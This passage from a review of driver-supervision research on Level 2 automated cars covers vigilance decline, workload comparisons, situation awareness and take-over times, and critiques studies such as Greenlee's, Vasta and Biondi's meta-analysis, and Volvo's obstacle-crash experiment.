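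Growing caution cannot account for this result, because more cautious drivers would have made fewer false alarms. False alarms stayed level in the first of Greenlee's three experiments, fell in the second and rose in the third, but all three experiments point to a loss of sensitivity. Together they are stronger evidence than any single result, although lapses could have produced some of the loss. The dangerous cars in the 60-driver experiment all stuck out by the same amount, so the experiment cannot show whether tired participants would have missed a more obvious hazard.

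Mishler and Chen (2023) also found this decline in *Boring but demanding*, in which 117 people watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and looked for hazardous vehicles. As time passed, they detected fewer of these vehicles and took longer to respond, and both their sensitivity and their criterion changed. The group that also did an occasional task unrelated to driving declined less than the others. An extra task related to driving did not help in the same way.

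Mishler and Chen suggest that short, infrequent breaks of this kind might keep drivers more alert. However, their participants risked nothing by turning to the other task, whereas a real driver would have to stop watching the road while the car still needed supervision. A break in which the driver thinks about something else for a few seconds but keeps looking at the road might be safer, but the driver can still miss a hazard.

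### Four cars on real roads

Researchers cannot stage such hazards on public roads, but they can measure vigilance there with a regular signal unrelated to the traffic. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* had already used this method in a simulator. According to McWilliams and Ward, 20 people monitored an automated motorway drive for about 42 minutes while listening for an unusual tone among ordinary ones.

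*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reports that participants' pupils became steadily smaller, which can be a sign of falling alertness. Participants also said their minds wandered more at the end, and their responses to the tones tended to slow. The experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so it can't show how much of the change over time was caused by automation.

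Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, used a detection response task to compare how quickly drivers responded across eight consecutive periods of driving. The 71 participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with the Level 2 system on.

Responses slowed over time, and they slowed faster when the automation was on. Averaged over all eight periods, response times did not differ between the two modes. If the averages really were equal, drivers must have responded faster with automation early on and more slowly towards the end. Researchers could therefore conclude that automation frees up attention if they measured only the first few periods, or that it uses attention up if they measured only the last few.

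Drivers' responses slowed more under automation, which suggests that supervising the car contributed to the slowing. If drivers had only tired of the task itself, their responses would have slowed equally in both modes.

It is less clear what deteriorated. The signals in this task are frequent and easy to notice, whereas Cabrall and colleagues found that those in the classic experiments were rare and difficult to notice. Responses slowed anyway, which could mean that the decline is robust. But drivers who respond more slowly to a light may still notice a stopped truck in time. They may also respond slowly because they have sensibly decided, late in a drive, that the traffic matters more than a researcher's signals.

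Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the pattern over time also differed among the four cars, so the size of the decrement in one Level 2 car is a poor guide to its size in another. Biondi and colleagues attribute these differences to the design of the cars' displays and controls. That is plausible, since a driver who has to work out whether a system is still on has less attention left for anything else. However, the cars also differed in many other ways, from the behaviour of the automation to cabin noise, and the researchers did not test different displays in the same car.

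### Does pressing a button count as supervision?

The main objection to all this work is that drivers do not normally press buttons for scripted hazards. Greenlee's 60 participants passed 15 or 30 stopped cars a minute and had to judge within a third of a second whether each one stuck out by 38 centimetres. A dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average at the lower rate and every 38 seconds at the higher one, whereas a driver on a real motorway may go for hours without having to intervene.

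A person supervising a real car also has no list of things to look for. The next problem might be a truck, a missing lane marking or a sudden swerve by the car itself, and the driver has to recognise it as a problem without prior practice.

A button press also doesn't show whether the driver would have avoided a crash. At 60 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard needs about 78 metres to stop. The stopped cars came into view at 53 metres, so even a participant who spotted every dangerous car immediately could not have stopped in time and would have had to steer around it. A sensible driver would also have been travelling more slowly in such fog.

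Cabrall and colleagues made a broader version of this objection. They examined 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications on driving. In 39 of the tasks, both the signal and the response were part of ordinary driving, such as correcting the steering when the car drifts. On average, these tasks had only 36% of the 18 classic features, and none had more than 12. The other 30 tasks, which often involved tones or lights, had 64%. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that experiments on driver vigilance have little in common with the situations in which psychologists discovered the decrement.

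Their percentages support a weaker conclusion. The publications gave too little detail to judge 46% of the features for the ordinary driving tasks, compared with 13% for the others. Only about a fifth of the descriptions of ordinary driving tasks stated how often the signals came. The features that were definitely absent made up 18% for the ordinary driving tasks and 23% for the others. The low overlap therefore comes largely from missing information, and driving may resemble the classic watch more closely than the 36% figure implies.

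The review also covered research up to 2014, before Level 2 cars were common. In most of the simulator tasks, participants had to hold a set speed or lane position themselves. This keeps a driver busier than supervising does, so the results may not apply to partial automation.

Realism alone doesn't seem to prevent the vigilance decrement. In 2014, Szalma and colleagues had observers watch for signals while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and found no decrement. They argued that artificial displays might explain many earlier findings of a decrement. But Greenlee's participants also moved through a three-dimensional scene, and their vigilance declined. Both results could be right if the decrement depends on factors such as how long the watch lasts and how often events occur.

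It is hard to say whether the artificial tasks exaggerate the problem or understate it. They may understate it because people in classic experiments did worse when signals were rarer, and failures on a real motorway are far rarer than in any of these studies. They may exaggerate it because many real hazards are larger than a 38-centimetre intrusion and stay in view for longer, and because a real driver has a strong reason to stay alert and can look at other traffic. Cabrall and colleagues found other vehicles in 91% of the on-road tasks but only 48% of the simulator tasks.

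Experiments with a single critical event resemble the supervising driver's job more closely. In these experiments, the car fails to respond to something in its path, or the automation switches off, and the participant has to brake or steer. In one that McWilliams and Ward list, 168 people drove a simulator for 10 or 30 minutes, with or without automation, before the event.

McWilliams and Ward report that drivers in studies of critical events commonly respond more slowly the longer they have been driving, and more slowly with automation than without it. This best answers the objection, because the participants braked and steered instead of pressing a button. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from short simulator drives. Greenlee's 60 drivers had only four minutes of practice, and owners who have used a system for weeks may watch it differently.

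## Mental workload of supervising compared with driving

Supervising a car takes less physical effort than driving it, but not necessarily less mental effort. An extra task might help if drivers lapse because supervising demands too little of them, but it would only add to their burden if they lapse because prolonged watching wears them out.

### Underload and overload

In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) describe the "underload" view that vigilance declines because an undemanding task leaves people insufficiently aroused. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) discuss two main ideas about how low demands could weaken attention. Young and Stanton proposed that a person's capacity for attention temporarily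 shrinks to fit an easy task. If so, a driver who suddenly has to brake has less capacity available than if they had been steering. Hancock and Warm proposed instead that people put in less effort when a task demands less.

The overload account is based on the finding that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful. It holds that sustained watching gradually depletes a limited supply of mental resources. "Overload" means that the watching itself is exhausting, even on an empty road.

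| | Underload | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Low mental demand, boredom, sleepiness | High demand, effort and stress, rising over time |
| Physiology | Signs of low arousal, such as a slower heartbeat and drooping eyelids | Signs of effort, such as a faster and more regular heartbeat |
| Performance | Can suffer within minutes; some extra activity may help | Good at first, then declines; extra tasks make it worse |

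The overload and underload accounts both predict poor performance late in a long drive, when an exhausted driver may also be drowsy. The vigilance experiments gave some support to each. Greenlee's participants found monitoring stressful and missed more hazards when cars passed more often, as the overload account predicts. But the performance of Mishler and Chen's participants declined less when they occasionally did an unrelated task, which fits the underload account better.

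### Why the two reviews disagree

In 2014, de Winter and colleagues pooled 32 studies of self-rated workload. The average rating was 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in highly automated driving. Ratings were lower in highly automated driving than in manual driving in all 15 studies that compared the two.

Vasta and Biondi's 2025 meta-analysis found no significant difference in workload between manual driving and Level 2 automation. It combined 47 results from 26 samples, half of them from real roads. The standardised mean change was 0.039 (95% confidence interval −0.076 to 0.154), where positive numbers mean manual driving was more demanding. The interval excludes even a small average change of 0.2, so the result is not due to a shortage of data.

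The reviews did not measure quite the same thing. De Winter's figures come only from questionnaires, and they include cars that drivers did not have to supervise. Vasta and Biondi also included physiological measures and reaction times:

| Type of measure | Standardised mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Physiological | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
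| Behavioural, mostly reaction times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |

Self-rated workload was lower under automation, as in de Winter's results, but the difference was not significant. The behavioural measures suggest slightly more workload under automation. Averaged across all three types of measure, the difference is close to zero.

Much of the drop in workload ratings in de Winter and colleagues' review comes from six experiments by Young and Stanton, which also supplied most of the review's data on display tasks. The scores that de Winter and colleagues list for these experiments average 61% in manual driving and 15% with automation, a drop of 46 points. In the other nine comparisons, the averages are 38% and 28%, a drop of 10 points.

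Young and Stanton's participants did the display tasks while they drove, so those driving manually had two visual tasks at once, and their ratings presumably reflected the strain of combining them. Vasta and Biondi found a similar pattern. People rated manual driving as clearly more demanding in five studies that included a non-driving task in both modes (0.578), but the difference was small and not significant in the twelve studies without one (0.059).

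Drivers who only have to supervise therefore seem to find it about as demanding as driving. But the confidence interval for the twelve studies runs from −0.262 to 0.381, so a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

Lower physical demand may also explain part of any drop in NASA Task Load Index ratings, since the driver no longer has to steer. In a 2022 simulator experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, which Vasta and Biondi summarise, total scores did not differ between manual and automated driving, but people driving manually reported more physical demand.

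The use of simulators could also have affected de Winter's results. Only one of the 15 comparisons between manual and highly automated driving used a real vehicle, a military truck. The average workload rating among its 11 participants fell from 51% in manual driving to 40% in highly automated driving.

### Conflicting results on real roads

Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that different measures of workload gave conflicting results even for the same drivers. According to Vasta and Biondi, 16 people drove for about three hours on real roads. Those who already knew Level 2 systems rated automated driving as less demanding than manual driving, while those who didn't rated the two about the same. Drivers reacted more slowly in the detection response task with automation, which researchers usually take as a sign of higher workload, but heart rate did not differ.

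*From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports Stapel's suggestion that drivers underestimate how much mental work passive supervision takes. That would explain how experienced users could give low workload ratings and still respond slowly. Alternatively, they may have been supervising less carefully. Their low ratings would then be accurate, and the slow responses would have another cause, such as drowsiness.

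In a study by Kim and colleagues (2023), eight people drove for 95 minutes and rated Level 2 as more demanding than manual driving, the opposite of what the underload account predicts. The researchers attributed this to the strain of supervising the system for so long. With so few participants, however, one or two people who disliked the system could have shifted the average considerably.

Banks and Stanton (2016) found a similar increase in 32 people, who reported more mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration with automation. Vasta and Biondi classify the system as Level 2, but Figalová and colleagues describe it as Level 3, which does not require the driver to supervise. If it was Level 3, required supervision cannot explain the extra demand.

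Lohani and colleagues (2021) measured the heartbeat and detection response times of 71 drivers, 39 aged 21 to 40 and 32 aged 41 to 64. Heart rate usually rises with workload, and its variation from beat to beat usually falls. Over 80 minutes on the road, neither average heart rate nor this variation differed between manual driving and Level 2 automation. Response times did not differ either. This evidence against a large change in workload is stronger than Kim's evidence for one, although heart measures may miss a small change.

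Heart rate can also change for reasons unrelated to workload. In Carsten's simulator experiment, it averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving and 75.6 with automation, but everyone drove manually first and heart rates tend to fall as people get used to an experiment. De Winter and colleagues also describe an experiment in which another vehicle cut in very close ahead of an automated car. The drivers' average heart rate fell slightly, from 73.4 to 71.9 beats a minute, when they should have been preparing to brake.

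Other physiological signs are even harder to interpret. Vasta and Biondi treat more frequent blinking as a sign of higher workload, but Solís-Marcos and colleagues describe it as a sign of drowsiness. In a simulator study by Damböck and colleagues, 24 people blinked more with automation and also rated it as less demanding. Drowsiness would explain both results. If more blinking is scored as higher workload, the two results cancel out when averaged, so an average near zero could partly reflect how researchers score the measures.

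### What a slow response means

Slow responses in the detection response task are similarly ambiguous. A driver might take an extra tenth of a second to respond to a light because they are working out whether the car has detected a merging truck, or because they are drowsy. Under the international standard for the task, a slower response indicates higher workload, but researchers have also interpreted it as a sign of drowsiness.

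Vasta and Biondi report that a 2018 study by Biondi and colleagues interpreted poorer performance with automation as lower workload. Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis counted slower responses as higher workload, and nine of its ten behavioural results were response times. The small increase in workload that these measures seem to show could therefore be a small fall in alertness. Vasta and Biondi acknowledge this problem and advise researchers to combine the response-time task with ratings or physiological measures.

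De Winter and colleagues review experiments with conflicting results. In one simulator experiment, 27 people responded to arrows on the screen in 1.35 seconds with automation and 1.97 seconds in manual driving. They missed 5% of the arrows with automation and 15% in manual driving. In Cha's simulator study, however, 25 people took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds in manual driving. Many complained of drowsiness, although each automated session lasted only about ten minutes.

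Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured response times and brain activity in 48 people during hour-long simulator drives. Responses became slower with automation only after 40 minutes. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second, increased at the same stage. Pi-Ruano and colleagues describe this rhythm as particularly sensitive to low alertness in monotonous tasks, so the drivers had probably become drowsy.

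McDonnell and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern on real roads. Their 30 participants, who had not used such systems before, responded more slowly with automation but became faster as the drive went on. They may have been busy at first working out what the car was doing, then needed less attention as they got used to it. A driver could therefore appear overloaded in the first hour with a system and underloaded on a later drive along the same road.

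Drivers who also talk on the phone may show a similar change over time. According to *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, a simple call imposed more workload at Level 2 than in manual driving after 10 to 20 minutes. Drivers were also slower to respond to signals at the edge of their vision. As the drive continued, workload in the two modes became similar.

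### Brain responses to sounds

Brain recordings can show how much attention a person gives a sound without relying on a button press. Scalp electrodes record a positive peak, called the P3, roughly 300 milliseconds after a sound that stands out. A larger P3 generally means more attention to the sound, and the P3 tends to be smaller when a demanding main task leaves little attention for anything else. If automation simply freed up attention, the P3 should grow.

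Solís-Marcos and colleagues found that it shrank. Twenty people aged 22 to 34 drove a simulator on a rural road, three times manually and three times with partial automation, for about five minutes each. The researchers told them the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to monitor it. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button for the high tones, a fifth of the total.

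With automation, the P3 was smaller and participants rated the mental demand as lower. They still responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones, and their response times hardly changed. An earlier brain response, linked to perceiving a sound, did not change. The participants apparently heard the tones as well with automation as when driving manually, but then gave them less attention.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues infer that underload reduces attention within about five minutes. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the drives were short, their order was random and participants did not feel sleepier in the automated ones. Complacency also explains the result poorly, because participants found 120 km/h more demanding than 70 km/h in both modes, and people who had left everything to the car would have had little reason to notice the difference. The experiment cannot show whether participants'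 capacity for attention had shrunk or they were making less effort.

Over the series of drives, the P3 shrank and participants became sleepier in both modes. Their ratings of mental demand did not rise, although the overload account predicts a rise. But the series included only about half an hour of driving, half of it manual, so the lack of a rise is weak evidence against exhaustion during long periods of supervision. Because performance on the tones stayed near perfect, the experiment also cannot show whether the smaller P3 would have made anyone slower to brake.

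Figalová and colleagues moved this kind of experiment to a test track, where 30 people drove a prototype car manually, at Level 2 and at Level 3. They heard beeps and occasional unexpected sounds but did not have to respond to them. The P3a, a form of the P3 that follows unexpected sounds, was largest in manual driving. Rated workload was about the same in manual driving and at Level 2, and lower at Level 3.

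Figalová and colleagues do not settle on an explanation for the smaller responses. Supervision may have taken up attention that could otherwise have gone to the sounds, or the drivers may have withdrawn attention from their surroundings. In an earlier experiment, experienced meditators had smaller P3a responses to distracting sounds while they meditated, which suggests that people can withdraw attention without a demanding task.

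The Level 3 results make withdrawal a somewhat more likely explanation. If competition for attention were the whole explanation, the response should have recovered at Level 3, where drivers did not have to supervise and reported less workload, but it remained smaller than in manual driving. This argument depends on the workload ratings being accurate, which Stapel's results give some reason to doubt.

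Vasta and Biondi interpret these experiments differently, taking a larger response to a sound as a sign of spare attention and therefore of lower workload. On that reading, a smaller P3 with automation means that supervising was more demanding than driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, partly because their participants also rated supervision as less demanding.

Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, found instead that eighteen students' brain response to unexpected sounds was largest when they looked at a still picture of a road, smaller when they watched a recorded drive meant to look like automated driving, and smallest when they drove a desktop simulator. This is what one would expect if steering uses attention and automation frees some of it.

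The students had nothing to supervise in the recording, because they could not take control of the car. That may explain why their results differed from Solís-Marcos's, but not why they differed from Figalová's, since her participants also showed smaller responses at Level 3. Steering a desktop simulator may have been harder for the students than driving a real car on a test track.

On longer drives, people's judgement of the task may not match their alertness. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, had 28 people complete two one-hour simulator drives at night, one with automation and one in which they steered against gusts of wind. The simulator controlled the speed in both. Average rated workload was 7.0 out of 20 with automation and 8.2 when participants steered.

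Participants' eyes were closed more of the time with automation, and their alpha activity was higher. Both measures rose over the hour in both modes. These results fit the underload account better than the idea that supervisors work harder than drivers. But beta activity, a faster brain rhythm that can increase when people try to stay vigilant, was also higher with automation. Some participants may have been fighting drowsiness, which would take effort even though supervising the car did not.

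The participants also watched for badly parked cars, as in Greenlee's experiments, and answered correctly almost 99% of the time in both modes. Each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, far longer than in Greenlee's larger experiment, so a driver whose attention lapsed briefly could still notice it. Scanlon and colleagues found no difference between the modes in brain responses to these cars.

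## Situation awareness and readiness to take over

A driver who has noticed a stopped car still has to realise that it is in their lane and that their own car will not brake for it. Most vigilance experiments end when the participant presses a button to report a detection, so they do not measure this understanding. Researchers who study situation awareness also ask how drivers interpret the scene and what they expect to happen next.

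### Endsley's three levels

In 1988 Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a Level 2 car is following a van on a motorway when the van changes lane and reveals a stopped car.

The driver first has to perceive the stopped car. A driver looking at the touchscreen won't see it, and one whose attention has lapsed may not either.

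For a driver approaching a stopped car, comprehension means recognising that the car is stationary and in the driver's own lane. This can take a moment, because a stopped car looks much like a slow one from directly behind. The driver also has to know whether the automation is still on.

Projection means anticipating that the gap will close within seconds unless the driver's car slows down. A supervising driver also has to predict whether the automation will brake. In *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, Merat and Jamson (2009) therefore treat drivers' understanding of what the system can and cannot handle as part of their situation awareness.

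Drivers can understand a situation and still act slowly, for instance because their hands are in their lap. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) quotes definitions from Merat and others (2019) that cover both control and monitoring. Drivers are "in the loop" when they physically control the car and monitor the situation, "on the loop" when they only monitor it, and "out of the loop" when they stop monitoring it, even if they are steering. A hands-off Level 2 driver should therefore be on the loop, but it remains unclear how much drivers must take in while looking at the road to count as monitoring.

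Drivers may also handle the car more roughly after taking back control. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Louw and colleagues that drivers reached higher sideways accelerations after resuming control from automation than in manual driving.

### Four ways to measure awareness

In the best-known test, the experimenter freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks the driver about nearby vehicles and developing conflicts. The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels. However, drivers may answer wrongly because they have forgotten something, and they may react well to things they cannot report afterwards. The 2026 article *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* notes that the questions can be intrusive. They may also teach participants what to watch for, and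 the experimenter cannot freeze traffic on a real motorway to ask them.

Hazard detection tasks don't interrupt the drive, but they mainly test perception, because participants can report a hazard without predicting what it will do next or whether the car will respond to it.

Eye tracking provides a continuous record without interrupting the driver, but the record is hard to interpret. In Damböck's simulator study, reviewed by de Winter and colleagues, the eyes of 24 drivers ranged more widely from side to side with automation than in manual driving (a standard deviation of 8.1 degrees, compared with 6.1). The drivers may have been checking the traffic more thoroughly or just looking at the scenery.

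Looking further ahead is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect uncertainty rather than better anticipation. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers looked further along their path when the car steered, and followed each point on it for less time. The paper suggests that people who aren't steering are less certain where the car is heading and look further ahead to compensate. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers also looked ahead more when the car steered, but avoided obstacles less smoothly after taking over.

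A driver's response to a sudden event, such as a car ahead braking hard, is the measure closest to what matters for safety. But response time alone cannot show why a driver responded late. The driver might have missed the danger, failed to understand it, expected the car to deal with it or had a foot too far from the brake.

### When automation improves awareness

The 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues concluded that automation can improve situation awareness when drivers want to watch their surroundings or are told to, but that awareness gets worse when they take up other tasks. Automation leaves drivers with spare attention, so their awareness depends more on how they use that attention.

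In two studies with real military vehicles, automation helped people notice targets around them. In one, 12 people looked for barrels, cones and other targets while travelling in a convoy. They found 47% of the targets when their vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In the other, participants viewed the surroundings on screens inside the vehicle. They spotted roadside silhouettes in 5.75 seconds with automation and 7.45 seconds without it. Their sensitivity (d′) also rose from 1.85 to 2.10 with automation, so they were not simply readier to report a target.

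Adaptive cruise control had a similar effect in some simulator studies. When Ma and Kaber paused the simulator to question drivers, those using adaptive cruise control answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for manual drivers. Each group had only nine people, but a later experiment with 20 people found a larger difference. In another simulator study, however, 14 of 15 manual drivers could remember at least one of four traffic signs, compared with 10 of 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control.

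The evidence that automation worsens situation awareness when drivers do other tasks is weaker. Barnard and Lai had six participants do visual tasks in a simulator while sheep or police cars suddenly appeared at the roadside. On average, 63% of participants noticed them with automation and 77% in manual driving, a difference of less than one person.

A task can also interfere without taking the driver's eyes off the road. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2010), in *Automated driving, secondary task performance and situation awareness*, had 50 people play Twenty Questions, a guessing game, during simulated drives. They responded worse to critical incidents when they played.

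The review's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for its favourable half comes mostly from people searching for objects that an experimenter had described to them. None of the military targets required the driver to take over. Spotting more barrels shows that automation can free attention for perception, but not whether a supervising driver would realise sooner that the car was about to make a mistake.

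### Merat and Jamson's braking cars

Merat and Jamson used hard braking to test drivers' anticipation. In the Leeds driving simulator, 39 people followed another car along an urban road. They drove one 18-kilometre section manually and let their own car control speed and steering on the other. Half drove manually first. During the automated section, they took their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but the researchers told them to keep supervising.

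Three times in each section, the car ahead braked at 6 metres per second squared, more than twice as hard as the automation could. Each time, participants had about three seconds to anticipate the braking from a cue, which was a vehicle pulling out of a side road, traffic lights turning amber, or an oncoming vehicle starting to turn across the road. Participants who understood the cue could brake before the car ahead did.

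Participants braked on average 0.4 seconds after the car ahead in manual driving and 1.89 seconds after it with automation. At 40 mph, a car travels about 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. The difference was largest at the traffic lights, where de Winter and colleagues give it as 2.5 seconds. Together with the average that Merat and Jamson report for this event, this implies that manual drivers braked about 1.2 seconds before the car ahead and drivers supervising the automation about 1.3 seconds after it.

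Participants also came closer to a collision when using automation, but the closest gaps are not a fair comparison. The automation kept two seconds behind the car ahead, whereas the gap in manual driving never fell below 2.54 seconds on average. People evidently chose to follow at a greater distance when they drove themselves. This difference in following distance less easily explains why participants braked later with automation, because drivers who are closer to the car ahead have more reason to brake early.

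It is unclear how much of the delay came from poor awareness. The researchers had told participants that an alarm would sound if the automation could not cope. Nearly everyone waited for it when the vehicle pulled out of the side road, as did about half at the traffic lights. They may have understood the danger but relied on the alarm. Merat and Jamson acknowledge that either trust or reduced awareness could explain the late braking. A Level 2 driver on a real road has less reason to wait, since the car may never sound an alarm.

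### How long a take-over takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review of take-over times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a critical event. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

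A car travelling at 110 km/h would cover 83 metres in 2.72 seconds. With the same hard braking as in the earlier example of a truck stopped 150 metres ahead, it would need another 67 metres to stop. A driver with an average response time would therefore stop right at the truck, and anyone who took longer to respond would hit it.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study to find out what lengthens a take-over. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

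| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver must act | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Request from the car, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible or vibrating request, compared with a visual one* | −1.41 s |

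The first row shows that a long take-over time isn't necessarily a bad sign, because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. The 2.72-second average therefore partly reflects how much time experimenters gave drivers, and doesn't measure how fast they can react.

Holding a device increases take-over time much more than looking at one, probably because the driver has to put it down before taking the wheel. Purely auditory or mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect. Age also had no clear effect in studies that compared younger and older drivers directly, though older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

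### Failures that come without a request

A take-over request tells the driver that something is wrong and that they must act now. In the experiment described in *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 article about Level 3 automation, the car gave a visual alert and an audible prompt, and drivers then had eight seconds to respond. Without a request, the driver needs situation awareness to detect the problem and decide that it requires action.

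Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, distinguish a system's known limits from malfunctions. A driver who has read in the manual that the car may miss stationary vehicles can at least look out for them, but cannot prepare in the same way for a software error that the designers did not foresee.

Comparisons within studies show that drivers take over faster when they receive a takeover request. Across the studies in Zhang's meta-analysis, however, the average takeover time was 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, probably because experiments without requests tended to use more urgent situations and lower levels of automation. Only 34 of the 520 conditions had no request.

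Averages also leave out anyone who never responded. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without an obvious warning just as the car ahead began to brake. Only 25 of 44 people responded, so an average would exclude the other 19, who were in the most danger.

Repeated trials further shorten the average response times. In 92 of the 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. A Level 2 owner may meet a particular kind of failure only once. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars do.

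Crash rates would be more informative, but only eight of the 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported them. De Winter and colleagues reviewed an experiment without warnings in which 43% of drivers in highly automated cars braked too late to avoid a car that stopped abruptly ahead, compared with 22% of those using adaptive cruise control. In another experiment, even inattentive drivers avoided a stationary obstacle when warned five or seven seconds in advance.

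Drivers sometimes respond well without a takeover request. Kircher and colleagues, also in that review, found that 29 simulator drivers generally took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it on when it could handle the situation. These drivers seem to have understood what their system could do, but many car owners may not understand theirs.

### Hitting an object in plain view

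*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which researchers at Volvo Cars tested 106 people on a track. The main result comes from 76 of them, who supervised a seemingly automated Volvo for half an hour before meeting an obstacle. A safety driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car, which followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and performed almost perfectly.

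In one study of 76 participants, the vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres away. The participants' car did not brake or warn them, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object. Their hands may have been on the wheel or in their lap, but all but one of the 76 looked ahead throughout the last two seconds, according to Pipkorn and colleagues, who analysed the videos.

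The drivers had enough room to stop. A driver who reacted within a second and braked hard from 70 km/h would have needed about 46 metres. But hardly anyone braked. The 55 who avoided the object steered around it, and only six of them also braked. About half of those who crashed never steered.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation that the car would deal with the object. The drivers saw it but did not understand that they had to act, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of projection rather than perception. The researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand, including that it might not respond to objects in the lane, and 60 of the participants had received detailed classroom training. Even so, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

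The timing supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped participants by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Both groups first showed surprise roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, which had been briefly visible from the top of a hill. The low-trust group started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust group only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 participants who crashed were in the high-trust group.

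But participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation. Trust also can't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 people in the high-trust group avoided the object.

Earlier inattention may have contributed to the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the half-hour beforehand, which found that 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead. They were watching the road just before the crash, but may by then have had a poorer understanding of how the car behaved.

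Pipkorn and colleagues explain how expectation delays a response using a theory from Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson (2018), *Great expectations*. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register, and people act to correct mismatches. An obstacle's image grows as a car approaches it, and in manual driving rapid growth prompts the driver to brake. A driver who expects the automation to brake tolerates more growth before acting. The theory fits the late steering, but Pipkorn and colleagues did not manipulate expectations in their experiment, so the results cannot confirm the mechanism.

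Participants hit the garbage bag and the car at almost the same rate (13 of 46 and eight of 30), so the result is not explained by people reasonably choosing to drive over a bag. All 76 met the obstacle with the automation on, so the experiment did not measure how many would have hit it when driving manually. With this many participants, the true crash rate in such a situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

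The track results also show how much a take-over time depends on when timing starts. If there is no take-over request, Soares and colleagues start timing when a danger becomes visible. The obstacle on the track came into view 11 seconds before the car reached it, then disappeared behind the vehicle ahead until about the last three seconds. A driver who steered 1.5 seconds before reaching it therefore took 9.5 seconds from its first appearance, or about 1.5 seconds from its second.

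### Seeing pedestrians but acting later

In 2026, Lee and colleagues measured looking and acting separately. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, by day and after dark. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. Half of these became real hazards, and in the rest the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

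Participants looked at the real hazards about equally early with and without automation. They spotted one harmless pedestrian sooner with automation, after 1.58 seconds instead of 2.07. But in all three dangerous events, they braked or steered later with automation. The table gives the average time at which they first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard became real.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
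|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

Darkness delayed the first look at pedestrians approaching from the left, but it did not change the effect of automation. The delay with automation seems to arise after the driver has looked. Damböck's study found the same. It timed responses from the first glance at the hazard, and when the car ahead braked hard, drivers took 1.60 seconds to brake with automation and 0.85 seconds in manual driving.

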